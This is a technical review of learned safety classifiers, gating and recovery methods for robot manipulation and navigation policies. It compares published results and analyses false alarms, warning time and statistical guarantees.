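The controller in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* replays the arm's recent motion in reverse, including the gripper commands. On one benchmark, this means the gripper opens when the arm retraces past the moment of grasping. If the arm has returned exactly to where it picked up a pan from a burner, the pan ends up back on the burner. But the return is only approximate, so a real robot might release the pan slightly above the burner or half off it.

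### Blocking collisions between two arms

The head in CoFreeVLA (Liu et al.) outputs the collision risk over the next 16 actions, the smallest clearance in millimetres and the time until the first collision. The clearance output distinguishes a miss of 2 mm from a miss of 20 cm, which have the same collision label.

The first labels come from simulation, where a program varies the policy's proposed chunks and a geometric checker computes the distances between the robot's parts. This produces 200,000 examples. Liu and colleagues then fine-tune the head on 350 runs of the real robot to account for calibration errors and uncertain grasps.

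At run time, the policy generates several candidate chunks and the controller selects the one with the lowest score. If even that score is above 0.85, the controller searches for a short recovery movement A that minimises

E(o, A) + k|A|²,

where E is the predicted risk and k sets how strongly the search favours small movements. The same head therefore triggers the recovery, guides it and determines when it ends. If the head underestimates the risk of some movement, the search may well select that movement, much as a policy can learn to exploit a learned cost.

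Liu and colleagues tested six policies on five two-armed tasks, with 30 trials for each combination. The table gives averages over the tasks.

| Policy | Trials with a collision, without and with CoFreeVLA | Task success, without and with CoFreeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| TinyVLA | 70% to 30% | 33% to 49% |
| OpenVLA | 60% to 25% | 40% to 56% |
| RDT-1B | 62% to 25% | 40% to 56% |
| SmolVLA | 50% to 22% | 46% to 61% |
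| π0.6 | 43% to 19% | 55% to 68% |
| APEX | 38% to 16% | 58% to 76% |
| Average | 54% to 23% | 45% to 61% |

With the gate, collisions fell and success rose for every policy on every task. The largest improvement came in pouring beans into a cup, where the two arms share a lot of space. Policies collided in 63% to 93% of these trials without the gate and in 20% to 32% with it.

Performance improved less on removing a pen cap, because the hands have to come close together. In one run, the gate treated this approach as a collision risk and the attempt failed, although the same policy completed the task without the gate. Liu and colleagues conclude that the thresholds should depend on the task.

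The exact figures need some caution because more than ten of the 30 collision rates reported with CoFreeVLA, such as 0.32 and 0.28, don't correspond to a whole number of collisions in 30 trials. Either the number of trials varied or the rates were calculated some other way. The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, which is to run the geometric checker itself on each proposed chunk. For collisions between the robot's own arms, the controller already knows most of the geometry.

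Liu and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time, using RDT-1B. In the next table, "recovered" is the share of blocked episodes in which the robot returned to safe operation and finished the task.

| Version | Collisions | Task success | Steps blocked | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 62% | 40% | – | – |
| Gate | 42% | 46% | 17% | 31% |
| Gate and recovery | 34% | 50% | 14% | 68% |
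| Gate, recovery and policy refinement | 29% | 53% | 13% | 70% |
| Full system, with clearance and time outputs | 25% | 56% | 10% | 82% |

Collisions fell by 37 percentage points, and the gate alone accounts for 20 of them. Each version ran 150 trials, so the standard error of a difference between two versions is about 5.5 points. The gate's effect and the combined effect of the later additions are both clearly larger than that. The separate effects of recovery, refinement and the extra outputs are too small to establish from these trials.

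The fall from 34% to 29% with policy refinement comes from giving risky examples less weight in the action loss, not from training the head and the policy together.

### Going back and trying again

*SafeLoop* takes safe positions from the arm's own history. Its predictor outputs a probability and a time for each of two kinds of hazard, giving four outputs in total. Body hazards include collisions, a stuck arm and uncontrolled motion, while object hazards include dropping things and knocking them over. If the first hazard is n steps away and the prediction horizon is τ steps, the target for the time output is min(n, τ)/τ, so 0 means the hazard is happening now and 1 means there is no hazard within the horizon.

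About once a second, another small network uses these outputs and the recent joint positions to choose whether to let the policy continue, record the arm's current position as a safe point, or move the arm back to a recorded point. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning in simulation, with penalties for hazards and unnecessary interventions. After the arm moves back, the policy computes a new chunk, which may differ from the previous one because many policies start from random noise.

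One decision per second is slow for a moving hazard, since a pan travelling at 0.5 m/s covers half a metre between decisions. A recorded point counts as safe only because its predicted risk was low when the arm was there, and someone may have moved into that space since.

With the policy OpenVLA-OFT on 24 simulated tasks, the share of runs with a body hazard fell from 22.9% to 5.7% (about 88 to 22 of 384 runs). Task success barely changed, going from 67.7% to 68.2%. For π0.5, the share of runs with a body hazard fell from 8.3% to 3.6%.

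The next table gives the results for π0, including a comparison with *SAFE*, the failure detector introduced earlier. The last four rows are for versions of *SafeLoop* with one part changed in each.

| Version | Task success | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| *SAFE*, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| *SAFE*, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
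| *SafeLoop* | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| New action instead of rollback | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Fixed thresholds instead of learned decisions | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| Predictor without images | 42.7% | 14.6% | 21.9% |
| Predictor with a single time step | 43.7% | 16.1% | 19.8% |

*SafeLoop* had the fewest object hazards and the highest success of the three full systems, while *SAFE* with backtracking had the fewest body hazards. The gaps are small, and the 3.1-point difference in object hazards between those two systems is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. *SafeLoop* attributes this difference to timing, because *SAFE*'s score often rises only after an object has fallen.

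Stopping runs on *SAFE*'s signal lowered the success rate by only 3 points, while stopping them on *SafeLoop*'s own predictor eliminated nearly all successes. *SAFE* predicts task failure, so many of the runs it stopped would probably have failed anyway.

On a real two-armed robot, *SafeLoop* reduced hazards by about 78% across three tasks, with 25 runs each. The researchers fine-tuned the predictor on labelled images of the real scenes but used the decision network from simulation unchanged.

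Backtracking can also raise task success. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* trains its head only on whether each run succeeded, and labels every frame with that outcome. On LIBERO's long tasks, success rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. The runs without the head had the same time limit, so the gains don't come from extra time.

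The study ran entirely in simulation and counted completed tasks, not collisions. Retracing a path also doesn't return objects to their places, and the robot can push them further on the way back.

A simple identity shows when retrying is worthwhile. Let S and F be the policy's success and failure rates without help. If the controller rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

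cF − bS.

On one set of tasks, π0.5 already succeeded 99.2% of the time, so a controller that spoiled 1% of those successes would lower the success rate even if it rescued every failure. The longer tasks leave more room for improvement, but poor settings can still reduce success there. When the controller triggered at a score of 0.90 and allowed long retreats, π0.5's success rate fell from 94.7% to 92.8%.

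### Trying another candidate

If the policy samples its actions, the controller can draw another chunk without moving the arm. Suppose 40% of the chunks sampled in a scene would hit the hand. If the samples are independent, the chance that five candidates would all hit it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so a perfect head would find a safe one about 99% of the time. Resampling doesn't help if every chunk the policy samples would hit the hand.

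The backtracking head can trigger a retreat, but it can't choose between candidate actions because it uses features that the policy computes before it generates an action.

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds a head for choosing between action chunks. The head uses features from a frozen multimodal network that receives the instruction, the image, the robot's state and the candidate chunk. One branch outputs a confidence that the chunk is valid, and the other estimates the chunk's advantage, or how much better it is than what the policy would normally achieve from that state.

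If the confidence is below 0.275, the policy samples another candidate, up to five in total. If all five fail, the controller executes the one with the highest predicted advantage instead of stopping the robot. The check is also off for the first 20 steps of each run, so it would not stop a dangerous movement at the start.

The labels come from a critic, a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate future reward. Sun and colleagues subtract a penalty from a chunk's advantage if a failure soon follows, standardise the result within each task, and mark chunks below a cut-off as invalid. A harmless but unproductive movement can therefore be marked invalid too, so the label reflects partly quality and partly safety.

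On four sets of LIBERO tasks, with 10,000 episodes each, average success rose from 30.8% to 37.6%. Sampling several chunks and executing one at random left success close to the original level, so the improvement came from the head's choices. The original policy was weak on most of these tasks, but on six tasks where it did well, success rose from 86.5% to 90.7%. Sun and colleagues did not report closed-loop collision rates.

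Choosing the lowest score among many candidates also favours chunks whose risk the head underestimates, so comparing more candidates is not always better. If one chunk in 50 is dangerous but gets a very low score, a controller that compares many candidates will encounter such a chunk more often than one that accepts the first safe-looking proposal.

### What the classifier adds and what the recovery adds

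Even a gate that rejects chunks at random can prevent some accidents, because the robot spends more of its time retreating. Shan and colleagues measured this effect by using such a gate as a control, with the same rejection rate as their head.

Their head scores each of the 16 commands in a chunk and the chunk as a whole, then uses the highest score, so one dangerous command is enough to reject the chunk. The individual scores also show when the danger occurs. The score for the whole chunk catches hazards that build up over several commands, such as a slow slip.

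To create training data, a program altered chunks of demonstrations, for instance by lowering the gripper into the table, and ran them. It labelled each chunk by the contacts, falls and other events that followed. This produced 25,434 examples, 7,392 of them risky.

The next table shows results on four simulated tasks, with 80 trials per version in each kind of scene. All versions except the first use the same retreat. The ContactGuard-style monitor uses a separately trained network to predict the outcome.

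| Version | Hazardous trials, standard scenes | Hazardous trials, varied scenes | Task success, varied scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 21.3% | 27.5% | 78.8% |
| Random rejection | 18.8% | 25.0% | 77.5% |
| ContactGuard-style | 11.3% | 15.0% | 81.3% |
| Head without imagined images | 12.5% | 16.3% | 80.0% |
| Full head | 6.3% | 10.0% | 82.5% |
| Perfect detector | 2.5% | 3.8% | 85.0% |

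In varied scenes, random rejection reduced the share of hazardous trials by 2.5 percentage points, and the full head reduced it by 17.5. Rejecting the right chunks therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The perfect detector, which rejects exactly the hazardous chunks, left 3.8% of trials hazardous. Those hazards presumably arose during the retreats or in some other way that rejecting chunks can't prevent.

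A retreat is useful mainly when it happens at the right moment, but the choice of recovery also matters. *SafeLoop* tested different responses on π0 with the same predictor. Rollback lowered body hazards by 15.6 points, while asking for a new action lowered them by only 4.2. An arm that is wedged against something needs to move away before the policy can continue.

The response mattered less for object hazards, where a new action achieved 16.7 points compared with 23.4 for rollback. Removing the predictor's images also weakened the protection, even with rollback still available. The classifier and the recovery depend on each other, so neither accounts for a fixed percentage of the benefit.

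On a second simulated benchmark in the backtracking study, retracing the arm's path raised success by 2.8 points. With the same head and threshold, success rose by 5.7 points when the simulator instead put the arm back instantly. A real robot can't do that, so the time and inaccuracy of a physical retreat may remove about half of the possible benefit.

Some hazards don't require a learned head. In 400 of Shan and colleagues' simulated trials, a geometric check with access to the true positions of objects reduced trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11. But it reduced trials in which an object slipped or fell only from 56 to 49, while the learned head reduced them to 25. Whether an object slips or falls depends on grip and balance, which distances alone do not capture.

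The head also worked less well on unfamiliar tasks. In larger tests, it cut hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% on tasks from its training data, and from 29.8% to 17.3% on four new tasks. On a real arm with staged hazards, adapting it to 258 checked examples reduced hazardous runs from 43 to 6 out of 60. A collision check based on a depth camera left 19 hazardous runs. The head raised false alarms in 3 of 60 runs without an obstacle.

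### Inputs, delay and order of training

The heads differ a lot in what they need to compute. The table shows one result for each, but the tasks and definitions of harm differ too much to rank the heads.

| System | What the head reads | Added time | Episodes with a hazard | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, six policies | A visual feature from the policy, arm and gripper positions, the chunk | Under 5 ms per score | 54% to 23% | 45% to 61% |
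| *SafeLoop*, OpenVLA-OFT | Three recent time steps of images and joint positions, the instruction, the proposed action | Runs alongside the policy on the real robot | 22.9% to 5.7% (body hazards) | 67.7% to 68.2% |
| Shan and colleagues, varied scenes | Current and imagined images, the robot's state, the chunk | 32 ms per decision | 27.5% to 10.0% | 78.8% to 82.5% |
| Sun and colleagues, four task sets | The instruction, image, robot's state and chunk, through a frozen network | 184 ms per check | Not reported | 30.8% to 37.6% |
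| *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, SmolVLA on long tasks | Features the policy has already computed | No extra pass through the backbone | Not reported | 61.0% to 68.4% |

Delay matters because the scene keeps changing during the check. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1.6 cm in 32 ms and about 9 cm in 184 ms. Resampling adds more delay. With Sun and colleagues' head, an average step took 1,098 ms instead of 614 ms, long enough for the same hand to move 55 cm. Some heads are fast partly because they use features the policy already computes, or because they are very small. Shan and colleagues' head has 1.7 million weights, compared with a billion in their policy.

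Four of these five systems leave the robot policy unchanged, and CoFreeVLA's gains were already large before any policy refinement, so a developer could get much the same protection by adding a head to a finished policy. These results are not evidence for joint training. Joint training might still produce features that make a gate more accurate, but none of these studies compares a gate on a jointly trained policy with the same gate on a frozen one.

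### A filter without safety labels

Some filters use no safety labels. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes one called KNOWS, which needs no training and uses the policy's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that weigh how much each piece of the input matters to another. A few of these heads reliably indicate the location of the object the policy is about to approach.

At each step, the filter treats that object as the target and everything else in the scene as an obstacle. If the arm is reaching for the pan, the hand beside it counts as an obstacle, even though nobody has labelled a hand as dangerous. A tracker follows the obstacles, and a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that keeps the robot's distance from each obstacle above a limit, then adjusts the command. *VLSA* uses the same kind of rule and changes the policy's action as little as the limit allows. Such filters come with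 formal proofs that hold under certain assumptions.

Other filters of this type use a vision-language model to identify the obstacles. This takes too long to repeat at every step, so they do it once at the start, and their choice of target can go out of date. In simulated scenes with moving obstacles, the attention-based filter did much better than a version that received the correct target at the start of the episode and kept it.

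The filter also has to account for the shape of everything it protects, including any object the gripper is holding. *VLPSA* (2026) points out that filters which consider only the gripper have difficulty when an obstacle lies in the path of a held object. In the kitchen, the gripper could stay well clear of the hand while the pan it holds hits the hand.

Exempting the target creates a more basic limitation. The robot has to touch the object it is reaching for, so the filter can't keep it away from that object. If someone tells the robot to press the pan against a person's hand, or the policy mistakes the hand for something to pick up, the attention heads may mark the hand as the target, and the filter would then not protect it.

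## From classifier accuracy to accident rate

Developers can measure how well a head separates safe actions from unsafe ones before they connect it to a gate. To estimate an accident rate from that accuracy, they also need to know how often unsafe actions occur, how early the alarms come and how well the robot responds.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the kitchen robot's decisions is unsafe. A head that always outputs "safe" is then 99.9% accurate, while one with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate is only 99.0% accurate.

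If u is the share of decisions that are unsafe, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

ru / [ru + f(1 − u)].

In 100,000 decisions, the second head flags 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones, so 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe decisions, 99% of its alarms would be real. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its alarms in the kitchen to be real.

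A robot that decides ten times a second makes 6,000 decisions in ten minutes. On average, the head would raise about 60 false alarms and 6 real ones in that time.

### Errors that cluster

Correlation between errors doesn't change the average of 60 false alarms in ten minutes, but it does change their timing. Successive camera images are nearly identical, so a head that misclassifies a towel as a hand in one image will probably do so in the next. If the errors were independent, only about 0.2% of minutes would pass without a false alarm. If they came in runs of ten, more than half of all minutes would have none, and the robot would be interrupted about six times in ten minutes instead of 60.

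Clustering is worse when the errors are missed hazards. A hazard that lasts for ten decisions gives the head ten chances to flag it. If the head had an independent 5% chance of missing it at each decision, it would almost never miss all ten. But if the pan hides the hand throughout, the head may well miss every one. Long hazards also contribute more decisions than short ones, so a head can have high recall per decision and still miss most of the brief hazards.

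*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) provides data on repeated scoring. The study ran a VLA policy on ten simulated tasks under changed conditions, such as a different camera position, new lighting or a reworded instruction, and 649 of the 1,400 runs failed. After every action from the tenth onwards, a predictor uses the policy's features and the actions so far to estimate the chance that the run will fail. The table counts an estimate of 0.5 or more as an alarm.

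| When the alarm counts | AUROC | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 actions | 0.685 | 59.9% | 36.1% |
| After 30 actions | 0.768 | 58.1% | 13.9% |
| After 60 actions | 0.850 | 70.7% | 12.5% |
| At any point up to action 60 | – | 83.5% | 50.7% |

A gate acts on the first alarm, so the last row describes it best. If each of the 51 scores had an independent 12.5% chance of a false alarm, nearly every successful run would have raised one. Only about half did, so the errors cluster strongly within runs. The first score alone flagged 271 of the 381 successful runs in the last row, so many of the false alarms came before the predictor had seen much of the run.

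These rates also come from a test in which 46% of runs failed. After 60 actions, 83% of the alarms were real. If only 1 run in 100 failed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 5% of the alarms would be real.

### From flagged hazards to prevented accidents

An alarm prevents an accident only if it comes early enough and the response works. Let r now be the share of hazards, rather than decisions, that the head flags. Let t be the share of flagged hazards that it flags in time, and s the share of those in which the response prevents the harm. Accidents then fall by

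r × t × s.

With values of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.684, so accidents fall by 68% rather than 95%. Out of 100 accidents, the head misses 5 and flags 19 too late. In another 7 or 8, the alarm comes in time but the response fails.

Late flags cause the largest loss in this example, so earlier flags would help more than better recall. Raising recall from 95% to 99% would increase the reduction to 71%, while raising the share flagged in time from 80% to 95% would increase it to 81%.

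Each factor applies only to the hazards that passed the previous step. A developer who takes recall from one test and the response's success rate from another assumes that both tests contain similar hazards. A fast-moving hand is hard to flag early and hard to avoid, so an average over slower hands would overstate the protection.

The product also leaves out accidents that the response causes. If A is the number of accidents without the head, F the number of false alarms, and c the chance that responding to a false alarm causes an accident, the new total is

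A(1 − rts) + Fc.

Suppose the kitchen has 100 accidents a year without the head, and the head raises 10,000 false alarms a year. If each sudden stop has a 0.2% chance of spilling hot oil on someone, the false alarms add 20 accidents, and the reduction in accidents shrinks from 68% to 48%. If the chance is about 0.7%, the false alarms cause as many accidents as the head prevents.

Other effects are harder to put into a formula. Frequent stops make tasks take longer, so the robot spends more time near people. A person who has to respond to the alarms may start to ignore them when only 9% are real. A late stop may also turn a hard blow into a light touch, which is still one accident in a simple count.

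### A higher AUROC without more clean runs

In one simulated navigation study, a better classifier did not prevent more first contacts. *Successful but Unsafe* compared several signals that might predict whether a robot will hit something within its next three actions.

Some signals came from the policy's own output: how evenly it spread its scores over the possible actions, the gap between its two best options, and its estimated probability of stopping. Their AUROC ranged from 0.301 to 0.673. Reversing the 0.301 signal would give 0.699, but the direction differed between policies, so developers would have to calibrate the signals separately for each policy. A head trained on the policies' internal features, which the study didn't test, might do much better, as Cercola and colleagues' probe did on a driving policy.

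Two signals from outside the policy did better. On the main benchmark, a clearance estimate from depth cameras reached 0.759 to 0.832, and a record of where the robot had already got stuck reached 0.862 to 0.981. The researchers then built a guard that uses both signals. When either one predicts a collision, the guard blocks the forward step, turns the robot towards free space and returns control to the policy.

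The next table shows the guard on one navigation system, ETP-R1, in a setting where obstacles stop the robot. A collision step is a forward step that an obstacle cuts short.

| Signal the guard uses | AUROC | Task success | Success without collision | Collision steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 |
| Movement history | 0.891 | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 |
| Depth | 0.811 | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
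| Both | – | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 |
| The simulator's own map | – | 62.6% | 61.3% | 0.2 |

Movement history had a higher AUROC than depth but didn't increase the share of collision-free successes. It flags a step only if the robot has already failed to move forward from the same position and heading. These flags are almost always right, since a robot that pushes against the same wall will fail again, but the first contact has already happened by then. Depth can warn of the first contact before it happens.

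In the last row, the guard responds the same way but has nearly perfect information about obstacles. Collisions almost disappear, so most of those that remain with the normal guard come from poor detection. Across the systems tested, 49% to 62% of the remaining collision steps occurred during the guard's own escape moves, when the robot hit a boundary that the depth cameras didn't show.

The accident rate also depends on what is counted. With both signals, collision steps fell by 83%, but the number of separate contacts per episode went from 2.60 to 2.65. The guard broke long pushes against an obstacle into several short contacts. For a robot near people, those short contacts could matter more than the total number of collision steps.

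### How early an alarm has to come

Suppose a gate needs 0.2 seconds to process an alarm and the arm needs another 0.5 seconds to stop. An alarm 0.4 seconds before the pan reaches the hand is early by most published definitions, but the arm cannot stop before the pan hits the hand.

Researchers define an early alarm in several ways. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) counts an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful run of the same task would have ended. On one set of tasks, its monitor, which keeps learning after deployment, flagged 48% of failures early, compared with 39% for a frozen version. The paper notes that such an alarm may still come after the failure has become unrecoverable.

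Average alarm times can also mislead. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages them over only the failures a monitor detects. Suppose one head flags 10 of 100 failures, always a fifth of the way through the run, and another flags 90 of them halfway through. The first head's average of 0.2 looks better than the second's 0.5, even though the first misses 90 failures and the second misses 10.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating a missed failure as one detected at the very end of the run. The two averages become 0.92 and 0.55, so the second head scores better. *ReAP* (2026) uses the same rule. A head that raises an alarm at the start of every run would still score a perfect 0, so *VLA-FAIL* combines the measure with precision, the share of alarms that are real.

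Developers can lower the threshold to get earlier alarms, but they also get more false ones. *SAFE* varied the threshold on simulated tasks, and its detectors matched or beat the alternatives on this trade-off between accuracy and warning time. *SAFE* also asked people to mark when someone should have stepped in, and many alarms came before those marks. With one policy, the detector flagged 40% of failures after the first time step.

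A detector that raises an alarm at the first step is probably responding to a difficult task or starting position, because the robot hasn't yet had a chance to make a mistake. The alarm could be a good reason to ask for help before starting, but it doesn't show when to stop the arm.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports later alarms. In three of four settings, one of the two *SAFE* detectors raised its alarm, on average, after the failure had begun. On unfamiliar tasks with the policy OpenVLA, the average delay was 27% of the run's length, or about 16 seconds in a one-minute run. The detector's real lead time remains uncertain because the two studies determined the start of a failure differently, with *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* using GPT-5.2 to mark it.

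Training labels can help a classifier detect failures earlier. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their probe on the part of each run before the failure, which raised early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative at the same false-alarm rate.

Elapsed time can also make a detector look better than it is. In many simulated benchmarks, successful runs end when the task is done, while failed runs continue until the time limit. A detector that only counted steps could then separate the two perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts every run of a task to the length of the shortest one before calculating AUROC. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 649 failed runs and 25 successful ones were still going after 160 actions, so flagging every remaining run would have been right 96% of the time.

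### New tasks and changed conditions

*SAFE* tested its detectors on tasks included in their training data and on tasks left out of it. The table gives the AUROC for the version that scores each time step separately and adds up the results.

| Policy and setting | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0, simulation | 0.735 | 0.733 |
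| π0 reproduction, other simulated tasks | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.868 | 0.642 |

The average fell from 0.814 to 0.780 in simulation, but by more than 0.22 on the real arm. The researchers suggest that the drop was larger on the real arm because its 13 tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. The real test used 30 successful and 30 failed runs per task, with three tasks held out each time.

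Thresholds also transfer poorly. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, *SAFE*'s false-alarm rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2% across sets of tasks. The rate for the paper's own monitor stayed between 8.2% and 8.9%, but rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed together.

A detector's performance can also depend on the policy it monitors. Seligmann and colleagues used the same method with two policies on the same simulated benchmark. The method scored 0.18 with one policy and 0.47 with the other on their combined measure of precision and delay, where lower is better. A developer who replaces the policy therefore needs to test the detector again.

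Some systems don't score every hazard. VLA-Scope, from Zhu and colleagues, first checks whether the initial image and instruction look unfamiliar, and runs its failure predictor only if they do. Of the 1,400 runs under changed conditions, this check classified 216 as familiar, and 45 of those failed without receiving a score. Even a perfect failure predictor could therefore have caught at most 604 of the 649 failures, or 93%.

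The check was weakest when only the layout of objects had changed, missing 39% of cases. It also runs only once, so it can't react if someone moves an object after the robot has started.

The predictor missed 190 failures at action 60, even when the researchers bypassed the first check and scored every run. In one of them, the robot was making small, ordinary movements, and the predictor estimated a 42% risk of failure. Soon afterwards, the robot almost stopped moving and never finished the task. There may have been no warning signs yet, in which case a better classifier wouldn't have helped at that point.

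### How a head changes the situations it has to judge

A test set covers the situations the robot reached when the recordings were made. Once a gate acts on the head's scores, the robot reaches different situations. It stops halfway through movements, backs away from people and restarts tasks from unusual positions.

Suppose the head's recall is 95% for forward swings and 60% for retreats, which hardly appear in its training data. Without a gate, nearly all hazardous movements are swings, so recall in the test is close to 95%. If retreats make up a third of the hazardous movements after developers connect the gate, recall falls to 83%, although the head hasn't changed.

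Repeated alarms for the same hazard can also inflate the measured recall. After the arm stops, the scene stays the same, so the policy may output the same swing again and again. The head flags each one, which adds many correct alarms to the count without preventing any further accidents.

Retraining the policy has an even larger effect on the situations it encounters. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Lian and Zhang, 2025) trained simulated robots to find objects in rooms. A predictor uses the camera image and the last action to estimate whether a step forward will cause a collision, and the policy receives this estimate as an input.

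In their full method, the predictor learns during the first million episodes, when collisions carry no penalty. The researchers then freeze it, and the policy trains for two million more episodes with a penalty for each collision. The table shows results in rooms the robots hadn't trained in.

| Version | Success without collision |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 60.0% |
| Predictor that keeps learning, no penalty | 60.2% |
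| Penalty in the second stage, no predictor | 63.3% |
| Full method | 65.3% |

The version whose predictor kept learning exceeded 80% in its training rooms but barely beat the original policy in new ones. Wang and colleagues think the policy came to depend on predictions that were almost perfect in training and less accurate elsewhere. They add that collisions became rarer as training went on, which changed the paths the predictor learned from.

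This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the paper doesn't report the predictor's accuracy in the new rooms. The full method also reached about 80% in training, so freezing the predictor reduced the gap without closing it.

They also tested an earlier design in which the policy and a collision predictor share an image encoder and train together, which is close to the experiment that is missing for robot arms. The joint version succeeded without collision 61.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the original policy. Its standard deviation over five training runs was 1.7 points, so the benefit was small at best.

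On a real robot, the full method reached the target without a collision in 12 of 15 trials, while the original policy never did. The robot sensed possible collisions with a laser scanner instead of the camera-based predictor, so the trials show that a policy can use a good collision signal, but not that the learned predictor works in real rooms.

In *Move, Don't Think*, Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to dodge balls and found that predictions of when and where a ball would hit made learning less efficient.

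### What to measure

A report on a safety head needs at least the following measurements.

| Measurement | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | Per hazard, with false alarms per hour of operation, on tasks outside the head's training data |
| Warning time | In seconds before harm, with missed hazards included, next to the robot's measured response time |
| Violation rate with the head on and off | From the same starting situations, including violations during stops and retreats |
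| Task success with the head on and off | With the runs that the head rescued and the runs that it spoiled counted separately |

Setting classifier heads to the same false-alarm rate makes them comparable. Counting false alarms per hour rather than per decision lets developers see how often the robot will interrupt its work.

Comparing runs with the classifier on and off measures the combined effect of the classifier and the response it triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) recommends evaluating monitors this way instead of relying on how well they predict failure. If both versions run from the same starting points, the comparison also shows how many individual outcomes improved or worsened. In *Successful but Unsafe*, the guard raised ETP-R1's success rate by 6.9 points, as 173 failures became successes and 46 successes became failures.

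Developers should also state how their simulator handles contact. The same guard raised success rates by 7 to 29 points when obstacles stopped the robots, mostly by freeing those that had got stuck. When robots could slide along obstacles, it changed success rates by less than one point but raised collision-free success by 4 to 12 points.

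## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

Developers can measure a safety head's recall and the robot's violation rate in tests, but predicting what the robot will do in a buyer's kitchen, where it hasn't been tested, requires assumptions. Claims about safety heads take four forms, which need different evidence and fail for different reasons.

| Claim | Example | What it needs | What voids it |
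|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | The head flagged all 300 staged hazards | A clear definition of a miss | Wrong labels or counts |
| Confidence bound | With 95% confidence, the head misses at most 1% of such hazards | Independent episodes from the conditions of use | Repeated or hand-picked episodes, new conditions |
| Calibrated threshold | On average, at most 5% of decisions go ahead and turn out unsafe | Labelled decisions that resemble future ones | A new policy, task or camera |
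| Proof about motion | The pan stays at least 10 cm from the hand | A correct model of the robot and its surroundings | An object that is missing from the model or in the wrong place |

### No misses in 300 hazards

Suppose a developer stages 300 hazards in which a bare hand reaches slowly towards the pan, and the head flags all of them. The measured miss rate is 0%, but the true rate p could be higher. If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

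p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the head misses at most about 1% of such hazards. If the head misses none in n episodes, the bound is about 3/n. A single miss among the 300 episodes would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound is much weaker if the episodes aren't independent. If the developer staged 30 situations and ran each one ten times with the same result, the test effectively contains 30 independent episodes, and the bound is about 9.5%. The bound is also weaker for small subgroups. A test with 270 bare hands and 30 gloved ones supports a 1% bound for that mixture, but only a 9.5% bound for gloved hands. It supports no bound for fast-moving hands if none appeared in the test.

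Choosing the threshold on the same episodes also makes the bound invalid, because one of several thresholds may have no misses by luck. A simple correction for ten thresholds is to divide the 5% by ten, which raises the bound to about 1.8%. The corrected bound still covers only whether the head raises a flag, not whether the flag comes in time.

### Choosing a threshold for a stated error level

Conformal risk control finds a threshold that meets an error level ε the developer is willing to accept. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to policies that generate several candidate action chunks and execute the one a verifier prefers. If every candidate is unsafe, such a system still executes one of them. BOKBO adds a head that scores the preferred chunk, and the robot abstains if the score is above the threshold.

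The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the head and freeze it.
2. Collect n new decisions, and record the head's score for each and whether the chunk was unsafe.
3. For each possible threshold τ, calculate R(τ), the share of the n decisions that score at or below τ and are unsafe.
4. Choose the largest τ for which R(τ) ≤ ε − 1/(n + 1).
5. In use, execute a chunk if its score is at or below τ, and otherwise abstain.

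The paper's formula selects the smallest such τ, which would block everything, so the researchers presumably used the largest. With 375 calibration decisions and ε = 5%, the threshold may let through at most 17 unsafe chunks. At the policy's usual rate of 8.6%, about 32 of the 375 would be unsafe, so the head has to catch at least 15 of them.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n calibration decisions and the new decision is equally probable. The new decision is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If at most a share ε of all n + 1 decisions would be carried out and turn out unsafe, the new one has at most an ε chance of being among them. Subtracting 1/(n + 1) counts the new decision as unsafe, because its outcome is not known in advance.

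Under exchangeability, the threshold is valid even if the head is inaccurate, though the robot then abstains more often. But the calibration decisions have to come from the system as it will run, so recordings made without the gate don't qualify if the gate changes which situations the robot reaches. *SAFE*'s calibrated alarm threshold has the same limitation. Step 2 also requires the outcomes of chunks that the gate would block, and these can't be observed while the gate is running.

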